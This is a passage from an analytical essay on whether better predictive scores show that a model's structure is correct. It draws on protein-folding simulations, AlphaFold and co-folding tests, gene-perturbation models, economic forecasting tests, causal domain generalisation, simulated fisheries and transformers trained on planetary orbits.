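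Real differences are about this small. A typical small protein is only 5 to 10 kcal/mol more stable folded than unfolded. Heo and Feig report differences of about 1 to 2.4 kcal/mol for the states between an approximate model and the native structure in *Protein Model Refinement via Iterative Molecular Dynamics simulations*. A longer simulation can't correct such an error, because it only brings the protein closer to the shape that the force field wrongly favours.

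### Simulations that moved away from the right answer

The best evidence of this problem comes from refinement, which starts from an approximate model, often a homology model, and tries to bring it closer to the native structure. In *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations*, Raval, Piana and colleagues (2012) simulated 24 proteins from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public. Earlier attempts at refinement by simulation had mostly disappointed, and nobody knew whether the simulations were too short or the force fields too inaccurate. Each of the new simulations covered at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as before.

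In most cases, the model drifted away from the native structure. Raval and colleagues also ran simulations that started from the native structure. These simulations didn't have to find that structure, so lack of time couldn't explain any drift away from it. The researchers concluded that the force field was the main limit, although it had recently folded a varied set of small, fast-folding proteins correctly.

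Researchers got some improvement by keeping each simulation close to its starting model, usually with restraints, which add a penalty for moving too far. *Methods for the Refinement of Protein Structure 3D Models* (Adiyaman and McGuffin, 2019) describes restraints as a response to inaccurate force fields. They work much like regularisation in the two-predictor example. Restraints improve the result even though they pull the protein towards the researcher's first guess with a force that doesn't exist in a real protein.

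Restraints first brought consistent success in 2012, at the CASP10 contest. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* (Nugent, Cozzetto and Jones, 2014) compared the teams with a "no change" baseline, which resubmitted the starting model. Michael Feig's group came first by running many restrained simulations of each protein and averaging the resulting structures. This method improved backbone positions for almost 90% of the 27 targets. The gains were small, though, and most teams made the models worse. Fewer than 22% of all submissions improved the main backbone score, and the largest gain was about 10 points on a scale of 100.

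Force fields also improved. In *Experimental accuracy in protein structure refinement via molecular dynamics simulations* (2018), Heo and Feig studied eight proteins and found that the simulated free energy was lowest very close to the measured structure in every case. The simulations still had trouble reaching that structure because they had to cross energy barriers that took microseconds or longer, and little pulled the protein towards the native structure until it was almost there. So in these eight cases the main obstacle was searching for the structure, which Raval and colleagues had thought less important than the force field.

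*Physics-based protein structure refinement in the era of artificial intelligence* (Heo, Janson and Feig, 2021) reports that physics-based refinement improved most of the team's starting models at CASP14 in 2020, including many from neural networks, but often made AlphaFold 2's models worse. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP14* (Simpkin, Sanchez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) reports that only four teams did better than leaving the models unchanged, and that the AlphaFold 2 models were largely impossible to improve. Many of the apparent errors in the AlphaFold 2 models were where neighbouring proteins touch in the crystals that laboratories use for measurement, and a simulation of a single protein in water leaves those neighbours out.

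### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lining them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. For example, if one becomes larger, a smaller neighbour may fit better. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in the fold. The network combines these clues with the shapes of similar proteins, if laboratories have measured any, and builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related. It turns the table into a three-dimensional structure, then feeds the result back in for further rounds. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 measured structures.

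CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids lie close to their measured positions. Deep learning raised the average for proteins without a usable template from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, according to Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*. AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020. It beat every other team on all but two of the difficult targets, and about two-thirds of its models were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Methods based on known structures had overtaken methods inspired by the physics of folding long before AlphaFold 2. Physical simulation was still useful as a final step in 2020, when one of the highest-ranked teams after AlphaFold 2 used it to refine another group's predictions.

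A simulation starts with little more than a protein's sequence and a force field, while AlphaFold 2 also draws on related sequences produced by evolution and structures determined over decades of laboratory work. Its success shows that these data were a better guide to the final shape than an approximate force field and a limited search, but not that the physics was wrong.

### Folding speed and folding pathways

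A very simple measure can also predict how fast a protein folds. The fastest simple proteins fold a million times faster than the slowest, as Plaxco, Simons and colleagues (2000) note in *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length*. Two years earlier, Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates*, had calculated a number called relative contact order from the native structure:

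contact order = (average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch) / (length of the chain)

Contact order is the average separation along the chain between touching amino acids, divided by the chain's length. An average separation of 6 places in a chain of 60 gives a contact order of 0.10. Across 12 proteins, those with a higher contact order tended to fold more slowly. The correlation between contact order and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of 0.81, compared with 0.20 for chain length and 0.13 for stability. The measure doesn't include forces, but it has a plausible physical basis, because bringing distant parts of a chain together restricts its movement more. Calculating contact order requires the native structure, so it can't predict folding speed from the sequence alone.

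The result did not hold up well in larger samples. The original sample had only 12 proteins, so the true correlation could easily have been anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94. Outeiral and colleagues tested 79 proteins and found that chain length predicted folding rates better than contact order did, the reverse of the original finding. *How Quickly Do Proteins Fold and Unfold*, a review, reports that later studies found no correlation between folding rate and relative contact order, but a correlation of −0.77 when they did not divide contact order by chain length.

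Outeiral and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether programs that predict a protein's final structure had also learned how the protein folds into it. Some proteins fold in one step, while others pause at a partly folded intermediate. The researchers collected 170 proteins whose folding had been studied in the laboratory. They modified seven prediction programs to save the structures they produced along the way, and DeepMind supplied the corresponding structures for AlphaFold 2. If a program had learned the physics, those structures might follow the real folding pathway.

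The programs did better than chance at telling one-step folders from the rest, but worse than a rule based only on chain length. That rule was right 66% of the time, averaged over the two groups, while RoseTTAFold, the best of the seven programs, was right about 61% of the time, as was AlphaFold 2. Length also predicted folding rates better than any of the seven programs. For 11 proteins, the researchers knew which parts of the intermediate had already formed. Only one program identified those parts better than chance, with 54% accuracy, and RoseTTAFold did worse than chance. Even in the best programs, including AlphaFold 2, 30% to 40% of the structures along the way had too many overlapping atoms to be physically realistic.

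This is good evidence that the programs' intermediate structures are not folding pathways. It is weaker evidence about what the networks have learned, because nobody trained them to follow a pathway. A program could represent the energies of different shapes accurately and still reach the lowest-energy shape by a physically unrealistic route. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 does something like this. When they gave it candidate structures without any related sequences, its confidence scores ranked the candidates by accuracy better than earlier methods did. They proposed that the network has learned an approximate energy function and needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search.

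### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. This is called co-folding, and drug designers need it because most drugs are ligands. AlphaFold 3 relies less on related sequences than its predecessor. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that, on a standard test where the programs are given the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places over 93% of ligands within 2 ångströms (Å), roughly the width of two atoms, of their measured position. The physics-based docking program AutoDock Vina manages about 60%.

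Masters and colleagues then changed the proteins so that the ligands should no longer bind. They began with an enzyme, CDK2, and its ligand ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. They made three versions of the enzyme by replacing all 11 amino acids that touch ATP:

| Change to the binding site | What physics suggests | What four networks predicted |
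|---|---|---|
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | The side chains that held ATP are gone | ATP bound in nearly the same way |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | The pocket is full, so ATP is pushed out | ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Each replaced with one of unlike properties | The shape and charges no longer suit ATP | ATP still in the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |

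The networks' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on a complex that was not in the data. Three of the four networks again hardly moved the ligand. The researchers also altered 285 complexes automatically and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly before the changes stayed where they were, and its confidence scores were little help in identifying these errors.

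Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the claim that the ligands would not bind rests on chemical reasoning. The claim is least convincing for the glycine version, which leaves an open pocket where ATP might still bind weakly. The networks also have to place the ligand somewhere, because they have no way to indicate that it doesn't bind. But the overlapping atoms can be ruled out without an experiment, and a force field would give them an enormous energy. The networks did respond somewhat to chemistry. When the researchers added chemical groups to a sugar so that it fitted its pocket less and less well, one network moved it out immediately, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

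A large test from October 2026 makes simple memorization a less likely explanation. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and another network, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their positions in those structures. A third network, Boltz-2, placed 53% that closely, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for ligands unlike any in its training data as for more similar ones. However, its training data probably included the protein itself, because earlier Mac1 structures were public.

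The networks did much worse when the protein changed shape to fit the ligand. In 20 of the measured structures a loop of the protein swings open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted 4 of 19 cases of a smaller twist, and also predicted eight twists that did not occur. Kim and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned specific patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics. They also had the networks re-rank candidate drugs for three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were worse at separating real ligands from false ones than the scores from docking, the physical method.

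### Predicting what a gene change does to a cell

Researchers have also trained large networks to predict how a cell reacts when one of its genes is turned up or down. These foundation models learn from measurements of millions of cells, and some researchers hope they will become "virtual cells". Unlike force fields, they don't start from a known mechanism, but their developers claim that they learn how genes are related. A useful test is whether they predict better than a method that hasn't learned any such relationships.

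Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. In one experiment, biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, and measured how active the cell's other genes became. The networks learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline used only the single changes:

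activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

All activities are on a logarithmic scale. If a gene has a value of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after A and 5.5 after B, the baseline adds the two changes and predicts 6.5 after both. Every network had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

Adding individual effects works well here because genes seldom interact. A pair's effect on another gene clearly differed from the sum of the individual effects in only about 4% of the possible cases. Those cases interest biologists most, and the additive baseline can't predict any of them. But the networks were no better at finding them than a forecast of "no change", which implies an interaction wherever the individual effects are large.

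For genes that were not changed in the training data, none of the networks consistently predicted better than the average response to all the changes in that data. The most accurate method was a small linear model trained on gene changes in another type of cell. This intervention data improved its predictions more than the foundation models' training on millions of cells did. The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

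Later results are mixed. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as open. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) lists newer models that beat the simple baselines, including TxPert, which uses a map of known relationships between genes.

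None of these comparisons shows whether building in known biochemistry improves predictions. CellBox, an older model that represents a cell's signals with equations, predicted the effects of untested drug combinations better than a neural network, but the two were not matched in size. The early weather models and the flu forecasts were not evenly matched either.

Stańczak and Niazi therefore propose to compare a model that contains biochemical equations with four alternatives of equal size, trained on the same data with the same tuning and computing budget. One is an ordinary network without the equations. Another has equations of the same kind but learns from data which molecules affect which. A third keeps the biochemical equations but scrambles their connections, and the last gives the equations' output to an ordinary predictor as extra data. Each model gets a score:

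score = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − error due to noise)

A model scores 0 if it predicts no better than the baseline and 1 if it is as accurate as the measurements allow. The gain from mechanism is the biochemical model's score minus that of the best alternative, which the researchers must choose before they see the test data. Suppose the baseline's error is 1.0 and noise accounts for 0.4. If the biochemical model has an error of 0.55 and the best alternative 0.64, their scores are 0.75 and 0.60. The gain is 0.15, below the 0.25 that the proposal requires, so the researchers could not credit the biochemistry even though the biochemical model would have predicted best.

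Stańczak and Niazi propose the unfolded protein response as a test case. This is a cell's reaction when too many of its proteins fail to fold, and ten equations describe it. The complete model would have 6,365 fitted parameters, of which at most 16 belong to the biochemistry, so without matched alternatives for comparison, a good score could easily be due to the rest of the network. They report no results yet, and their main test would use only three genes left out of the training data. They chose this response because biologists know its connections well and can measure most of its parts directly. If the equations don't help even here, that would be strong evidence against building them into models for this kind of prediction. If they do help, the result might not carry over to parts of the cell that biologists understand less well.

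## What a predictive score can say about structure

Stańczak and Niazi start from a known mechanism and ask whether it improves predictions. Scientists often reason in the other direction: one model predicts better than its rivals, so its structure is probably right. That inference needs three premises:

1. The model with the true structure would get the best score.
2. The test can tell the competing structures apart.
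3. People will use the model in conditions like those of the test.

People usually care about a model's structure because they plan to rely on the model somewhere new, such as under a policy that no government has tried. That is why the last premise matters, even though a model could have the right structure without ever being used again.

### Would the true structure score best?

A grade 1 model with the right starting conditions and inputs has the best expected result on any proper score. In practice, the models being compared are fitted and approximate, and the one with the better structure can score worse. The true two-predictor equation predicted worse than the false one in small samples. The standard fitting method gave the wrong growth rate for the logistic map. Richardson had nearly the right equations for the atmosphere but started them from unbalanced winds. A location shift can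 leave a correct economic model with an outdated average.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used the trade-off between fit and estimation error to explain why scientists prefer simple theories even though nature may not be simple. They relied on the theorem behind AIC, which estimates a fitted model's predictive accuracy by subtracting one from its log-likelihood for each parameter. AIC would leave out a parameter that raised the log-likelihood by only 0.6, even if the parameter represented a real influence. A simpler model can therefore have better expected accuracy without being more likely to be true. This gives scientists a good reason to prefer simpler models, but it also weakens the inference from a model's accuracy to the correctness of its structure. Sober later accepted that scientists may sometimes do well to choose a model they know is false.

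In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws of physics explain a great deal but don't accurately describe what happens. The law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if both also carry an electric charge, the actual force is different. Physicists can add those two forces together, but in messier situations they often have no law for combining the influences, so they add corrections that don't follow from any fundamental law. If Cartwright is right, we shouldn't expect the model with the most fundamental laws to predict best. Early weather forecasters made a similar correction when they divided the depth of their single layer by about four to fix the motion of the long waves. But weather forecasting also shows the limits of her view, because forecasts improved after forecasters switched in 1966 to a model closer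 to the fundamental equations.

David Hendry writes about economies, where averages shift without warning. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, conclude that a model's agreement with theory and past data is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting well. One of their reasons is that the same model can give very different forecasts depending on how forecasters correct its intercept, so a good record may be due to the correction alone. Fixing one fault may also bring no improvement while others remain. For example, a better method of estimating parameters won't help if the trend has just shifted.

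On this view, forecasting success and failure both reveal little about causes. That is persuasive for economies but too strong as a general rule. Kepler's errors for Mars fell about tenfold when he corrected the Earth's motion, and because the planets' behavior was stable, the improvement was evidence for the correction. Clements and Hendry also make an exception for forecasts of what a new policy will do, writing that a run of accurate ones does require a model that behaves like the economy.

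### Can the test tell the structures apart?

A small difference in score can take thousands of test cases to detect. In the two-predictor example with 50 observations, the false model's expected squared error was only 0.03 lower. The difference between the two models' squared errors on one test case has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a forecaster would need nearly 8,000 test cases, more than most economists or ecologists have, to show that the gap was not due to chance.

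Some differences in structure hardly affect the data. In Hendry's small simulated economy, standard tests mostly missed the changed coefficients. In a similar economy, Clements and Hendry changed every intercept and every feedback by 30 to 100 times the size of a typical random shock but kept the long-run averages the same. The series looked almost identical to one in which nothing had changed. When they instead moved the averages by three times the size of a typical shock, the break was obvious.

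Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*, measured how often a forecasting test would detect a wrong model. They treated the Smets–Wouters DSGE model, with its published parameters, as the truth and used it to generate 1,000 artificial histories of 200 quarters. They then made false versions of the model by alternately raising and lowering its parameters by a fixed percentage. For the last 67 quarters of every history, they compared each version's forecasts with those of a vector autoregression.

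The test divides the DSGE model's root mean squared error by the autoregression's. It rejects a version if that ratio is above the 95th percentile of the true model's ratios across histories, so by design it wrongly rejects the true model 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of histories in which the test rejected each version, for growth, inflation and interest rates taken together.

| Error in the parameters | Forecasts one year ahead | Forecasts two years ahead | Simulation test |
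|---|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3% | 9.4 | 5.2 | 52.1 |
| 7% | 22.9 | 6.6 | 99.4 |
| 10% | 36.2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 15% | 73.8 | 29.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 90.7 | 100 |

At one year, versions with errors below 7% still forecast better on average than the autoregression. At two years, the break-even error was 15%, and the test rejected the version with that error in fewer than a third of histories. The test was also poor at identifying a good model, since the true model did significantly better than a break-even model in only 17% of histories at one year and 19% at two.

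Minford and colleagues suggest that the false versions went undetected because each one had its random shocks refitted. Wrong parameters left larger and more persistent errors, and projecting those errors forward offset some of the loss in forecast accuracy.

The last column comes from indirect inference, which simulates many histories from a model, fits a small autoregression to each, and checks whether the coefficients from the real data would be unusual among them. It detected errors far more often. Patrick Minford helped develop the method, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

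The study concludes that a badly wrong model may still beat an autoregression. Its simulations support only a weaker claim, because every false version kept the true equations and changed only the parameter values. The forecasting test also rejected nearly all the versions whose parameters were off by 20%. (The study's text puts the two-year rejection rate at no more than 40% even for these, but its table gives 90.7%.) A result from real data is more worrying. When its developers tested the Smets–Wouters model on US data, its joint forecast error was about 20% below the autoregression's at one year and 34% below it at two. Yet indirect inference strongly rejected the same model on US data. If that rejection was right, a wrong model forecast much better than the autoregression.

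### Will later uses resemble the test?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples was the assumption that each leaf on a tree seeks the most sunlight, which is false but correctly predicts that leaves will be denser on the sunny side. People often cite Friedman in support of choosing models by their forecasts, but he also wanted theories to predict the consequences of any change in circumstances. That is a much harder test than most forecasting contests, and a forecast of "no change" fails it.

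In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a road test without looking under the hood. After a drive around the block, looking under the hood helps the buyer predict how the car will do on a mountain. It would add nothing if the buyer could first drive the car on every road in all weathers for years. Inspecting a theory's assumptions is useful for the same reason, even to someone who cares only about predictions.

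Many machine learning researchers hoped that causal structure would help models cope with new conditions. If a model predicts an outcome from all of the outcome's direct causes, and the way those causes produce the outcome never changes, then the model has the lowest possible worst-case error, however much everything else changes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether causal structure helps in practice. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, training models in some settings and testing them in others.

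One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the settings were racial groups. Of the 25 features in the data, Nastl and Hardt counted four as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, such as obesity, were arguable causes, since diabetes can also affect a person's weight. Six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

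In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new settings, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to a new setting. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in new settings. Special methods for learning stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the causes and arguable causes.

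The comparison was uneven, though, because in seven tasks the models restricted to clear causes mostly predicted the most common answer. Those tasks show that four or five known causes contain little information, not that causal relationships fail to hold in new places. Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets where those methods predict better. They don't claim to have refuted the theory.

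Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposedly causal features were the least stable ones. In the income prediction task, for example, the relationship between income and place of birth varied greatly between settings, while many non-causal features barely changed. They take this as a sign of wrong labels or unmeasured causes, but the causal relationships themselves could also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California, and Cartwright argues in her later work that causes often operate only within narrow limits.

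Machlanski and colleagues also made up an example in which the causal model wins:

outcome = a × x + s × b × r + noise

Here x is a cause and r is another feature, whose link to the outcome has strength s. The example is slightly awkward because r enters the equation just as x does and so looks equally causal. Models were trained with s = 1 and tested with s = −1, which reverses the link. Suppose that b and the variances of r and the noise are all 1. The model that uses both features then has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model, which ignores r, has 1 + s². These errors are 1 and 2 before the reversal, and 5 and 2 after it. They are equal at s = ½, so the causal model predicts better only if the link loses more than half its strength.

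A different reply explains why non-causal features help in the first place. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider an outcome with two causes, one of which nobody has measured:

outcome = hidden cause + known cause + noise

proxy = hidden cause − known cause + noise

The causes and noises are all independent, with variance 1. Adding the known cause to the proxy leaves the hidden cause plus noise, and half of that sum is the best guess at the hidden cause. The table gives the expected squared errors of two models that learn their weights before anything changes.

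| Change in the new setting | Known cause only | Known cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | **1.5** |
| Average of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | **2.5** |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 added to the proxy | **2** | 2.5 |

The causal model predicts better only when something damages the proxy. When the hidden cause shifts, the causal model does much worse, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome has not changed. Zuo and Wang propose examining the proxy in the new setting, before any outcomes are known, and dropping it if its variance or correlations suggest damage. In this example, the added noise raises the proxy's variance from 3 to 7. But an equal increase in the hidden cause's variance would produce identical data and make the proxy more valuable than before. Their method improved predictions in two applications, though only slightly for census incomes.

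*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more generally that popular test collections don't include the kinds of change that would hurt models relying on unstable correlations. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a contrasting example, in which models learn to predict lung cancer from an observational study. The model with every feature did slightly better on another observational study, but the causal model did better on a randomized trial, which assigns exposure at random.

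These replies explain the 16 results well but don't overturn them. Nastl and Hardt had themselves found in simulations that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. Whether the best predictor in one setting stays the best in the next depends on what changes between them, and a score from the old setting can't show what will change.

### The forecast trap

A model can lead to bad decisions even if its forecasts remain accurate while it is being used to make them. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated fisheries. In one, a manager wants to protect cormorants and also catch bass and herring, but can count only the cormorants and the bass. Model A accurately predicts both populations far into the future. Choosing the fishing effort that looks best under model A leads to steady declines, as the model predicted, and achieves 38% of the possible benefit.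 Model B predicts too many bass and too few cormorants, yet following it achieves nearly the maximum benefit.

Both models simplify a five-species system, so they are grade 3, but model A represents who eats whom more accurately. Model A therefore had both the better forecasts and the better structure here, but the manager would still have done better with model B.

This can happen in a simpler fishery with one species, where the manager sets a catch limit each year. Keeping the stock at the size where it grows fastest gives roughly the best long-run catch. Model 1 is badly wrong about how much the stock grows, but its growth curve peaks at the right stock size. Model 2 follows the true growth curve closely and forecasts much better, but its curve peaks at too small a stock size, so its catch limits lead to overfishing.

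Learning from the forecasts made the outcome worse. Boettiger gave a simulated manager 99% confidence in model 1 at the start and updated that confidence each year according to how well the two models had predicted the stock. After a single update, the manager was nearly certain of model 2. Compared with using model 1 throughout, learning reduced the fishery's value by 58% with two candidate models and by 32% with 42. The manager had no reason to suspect a problem, because model 2 had predicted the poor catches.

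An earlier version, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives two conditions for the trap: the true model is not among the candidates, and some false model leads to the same best policy as the true one. Both conditions are probably common, but Boettiger does not claim to know how often the trap itself occurs. One way out is to try an action that is not optimal under any candidate model. If the manager cut the catch for a few years, the stock would grow to sizes at which model 2's errors are easier to see.

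### Surprising cases and hindsight

The famous cases in which a correct model predicts worse than a crude one can't show how often a predictive score misleads, because people retell them for being surprising. Papers rarely report that Newton's laws have predicted another eclipse. Suppose that the better of two structures predicts better in 80 out of 100 comparisons. Someone who collected only the surprises would have 20 cases, and the score would favor the worse structure in all of them, even though it favored the better one in most of the 100.

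Contests whose rules are announced before the outcomes are known give fairer evidence, and their results are mixed. Statistical models did better than mechanistic ones in the 2015–16 flu contest, but in 2022–23 mechanistic models came both first and last. The algebraic result doesn't depend on which cases are chosen. Including a true but weak influence in a model will worsen its predictions whenever the sample is small enough, and the only open question is how often real samples are that small.

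People may call a model correct only in hindsight. No astronomer in 1600 could have cited Kepler's later success as a reason to prefer Copernicus. Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers write the true equations themselves, as Perretti, Minford, Boettiger and their colleagues did. Other evidence also strongly supported Richardson's physics long before it produced a good forecast. The objection is much stronger against the exchange-rate theories and phrase-structure grammars, which are grade 4. When one of those predicts worse than a crude model, the simplest explanation may be that it is wrong.

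### Getting more out of the scores

Forecasters who have only scores can plot them against sample size to help separate estimation error from error caused by a false model form. In the two-predictor example, moving from 50 to 100 observations halves the true model's avoidable error but cuts the false model's by less than a third, because its bias remains. If a model predicts worse than its rival but the gap narrows as the sample grows, it may be worth collecting more data instead of rejecting the model. The plot would mislead an ecologist who used the standard fitting method for a chaotic population, because longer time series made the model harder to fit that way.

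A plot of forecast error against the horizon can point to other causes. Errors that are large from the first step suggest bad starting data, as in Richardson's forecast. In a chaotic system, errors start small, grow quickly and level off. After a location shift, forecasts miss in the same direction quarter after quarter.

Forecasters should also score rare conditions separately. Good average scores hid the learned weather models' trouble with record-breaking heat, and a language model's perplexity barely depends on whether it gets distant verbs right. In many machine learning tests, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that this pattern can come from pooling unlike examples, and finds coherent groups where it doesn't hold. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues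 (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse it, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data. It's best to choose the groups before looking at the scores, because anyone who searches enough groups will find one where their preferred model scores best.

The most direct way to find out what a win is worth is to simulate the contest. Suppose an epidemiologist has 60 weeks of case counts, and a transmission model has forecast the last 20 weeks better than an autoregression. The epidemiologist can proceed as follows:

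1. Fit the transmission model to the real record and use it to generate 1,000 artificial records of 60 weeks.
2. Fit both models to the first 40 weeks of each artificial record, forecast the last 20, and count how often the transmission model wins.
3. Do the same with 1,000 records generated by the autoregression.

Suppose the transmission model wins 55% of the time when it generated the data and 40% of the time when the autoregression did. Its win on the real record is then about 1.4 times (0.55/0.40) as likely if the transmission model is true as if the autoregression is true. This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds. If the epidemiologist initially thought the two models equally likely, the win raises the probability that the transmission model is true from 50% to only 58%.

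The table compares this contest with two others, again with invented numbers.

| | Weak test | Strong test | Test that favours the autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission model wins when it is true | 55% | 95% | 30% |
| Transmission model wins when the autoregression is true | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio if it wins | 1.4 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Probability that it is true after a win | 58% | 90% | 86% |
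| Likelihood ratio if it loses | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Probability that it is true after a loss | 43% | 5% | 42% |

In the last column, the transmission model usually predicts worse even when it is true, perhaps because its parameters are hard to fit. A worse score there is therefore little evidence against the model, but a better score would be strong evidence for it.

The rejection rates that Minford and colleagues report allow the same calculation. The true DSGE model passes the one-year forecasting test 95% of the time, and a version with 7% errors passes 77.1% of the time. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and would raise a 50% belief in the true version to 55%. The false version passes the indirect inference test only 0.6% of the time, so a pass on that test has a likelihood ratio of about 158 and would raise the same 50% belief to over 99%.

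Counting wins ignores their size, so if the transmission model's real error was 20% lower than the autoregression's, the epidemiologist should count how many artificial records gave a margin close to 20%. If 30 of the first thousand did and 5 of the second thousand did, the ratio is 6. The parameters behind the artificial records are also uncertain, so varying them over a plausible range is better than relying on a single fit.

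A more serious limitation is that the ratio only compares the candidates, and both may be false. The simulations offer a partial check. If the transmission model's error on the real record is larger than its error on 990 of the 1,000 records simulated from it, something is probably wrong with the model, even if it beat the autoregression. But a false model can pass this check. In the simulated fishery, model 2's forecasts kept matching the observations while the catch limits based on it depleted the stock.

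When the scores can't settle the matter, forecasters can keep several models and average them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a related problem, in which someone has plenty of data from an old setting, a few observations from a new one, and several candidate models that use different sets of features. For linear models, what matters is the gap in expected squared error between the best candidate and the others:

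gap needed ≈ log(number of candidates) / (number of new observations)

A careful averaging method can do about as well as the best candidate if the gap is well above this level, the old data are plentiful, and the inputs haven't changed too much. Below this level, no method can reliably exploit the best candidate, even with unlimited old data. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error may require a larger gap, one that shrinks only with the square root of the number of new observations. Ignoring constants and the number of candidates, exploiting a gap of 0.01 would take about 100 new observations with careful averaging and 10,000 with simple picking. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes in the underlying mechanisms tend to widen the gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different from the old one.

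An average of models can predict well without identifying the right structure, and one that adjusts its weights to recent scores can soon depend on a single model. In Boettiger's fishery, this happened after one update. To keep model 1 in the average, the manager would have had to give it a minimum weight regardless of its score, for some reason other than its forecasts.

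## World models in AI: accurate prediction without the true dynamics

The manager in Boettiger's fishery could read the equations of both candidate models, but nobody writes the equations of a neural network that learns to predict. The network may still have a world model, an internal representation of the states of the system it predicts and how they change, but researchers have to test for one. Planetary orbits are a convenient test case because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity both predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's law includes the force that moves it.

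### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. The network predicted the planets' next positions from their positions so far. On solar systems outside its training data, its R² (the share of the variation its predictions explain) was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a "no change" forecast.

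The researchers then trained the network further, on a small amount of new data, to predict the force between a planet and its sun. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). None contained both masses and the distance, and three left out the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses and distances.

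That comparison was unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, which nobody could infer from positions alone. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motions. The search again found a nonsensical formula, m₁ / eʳ, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

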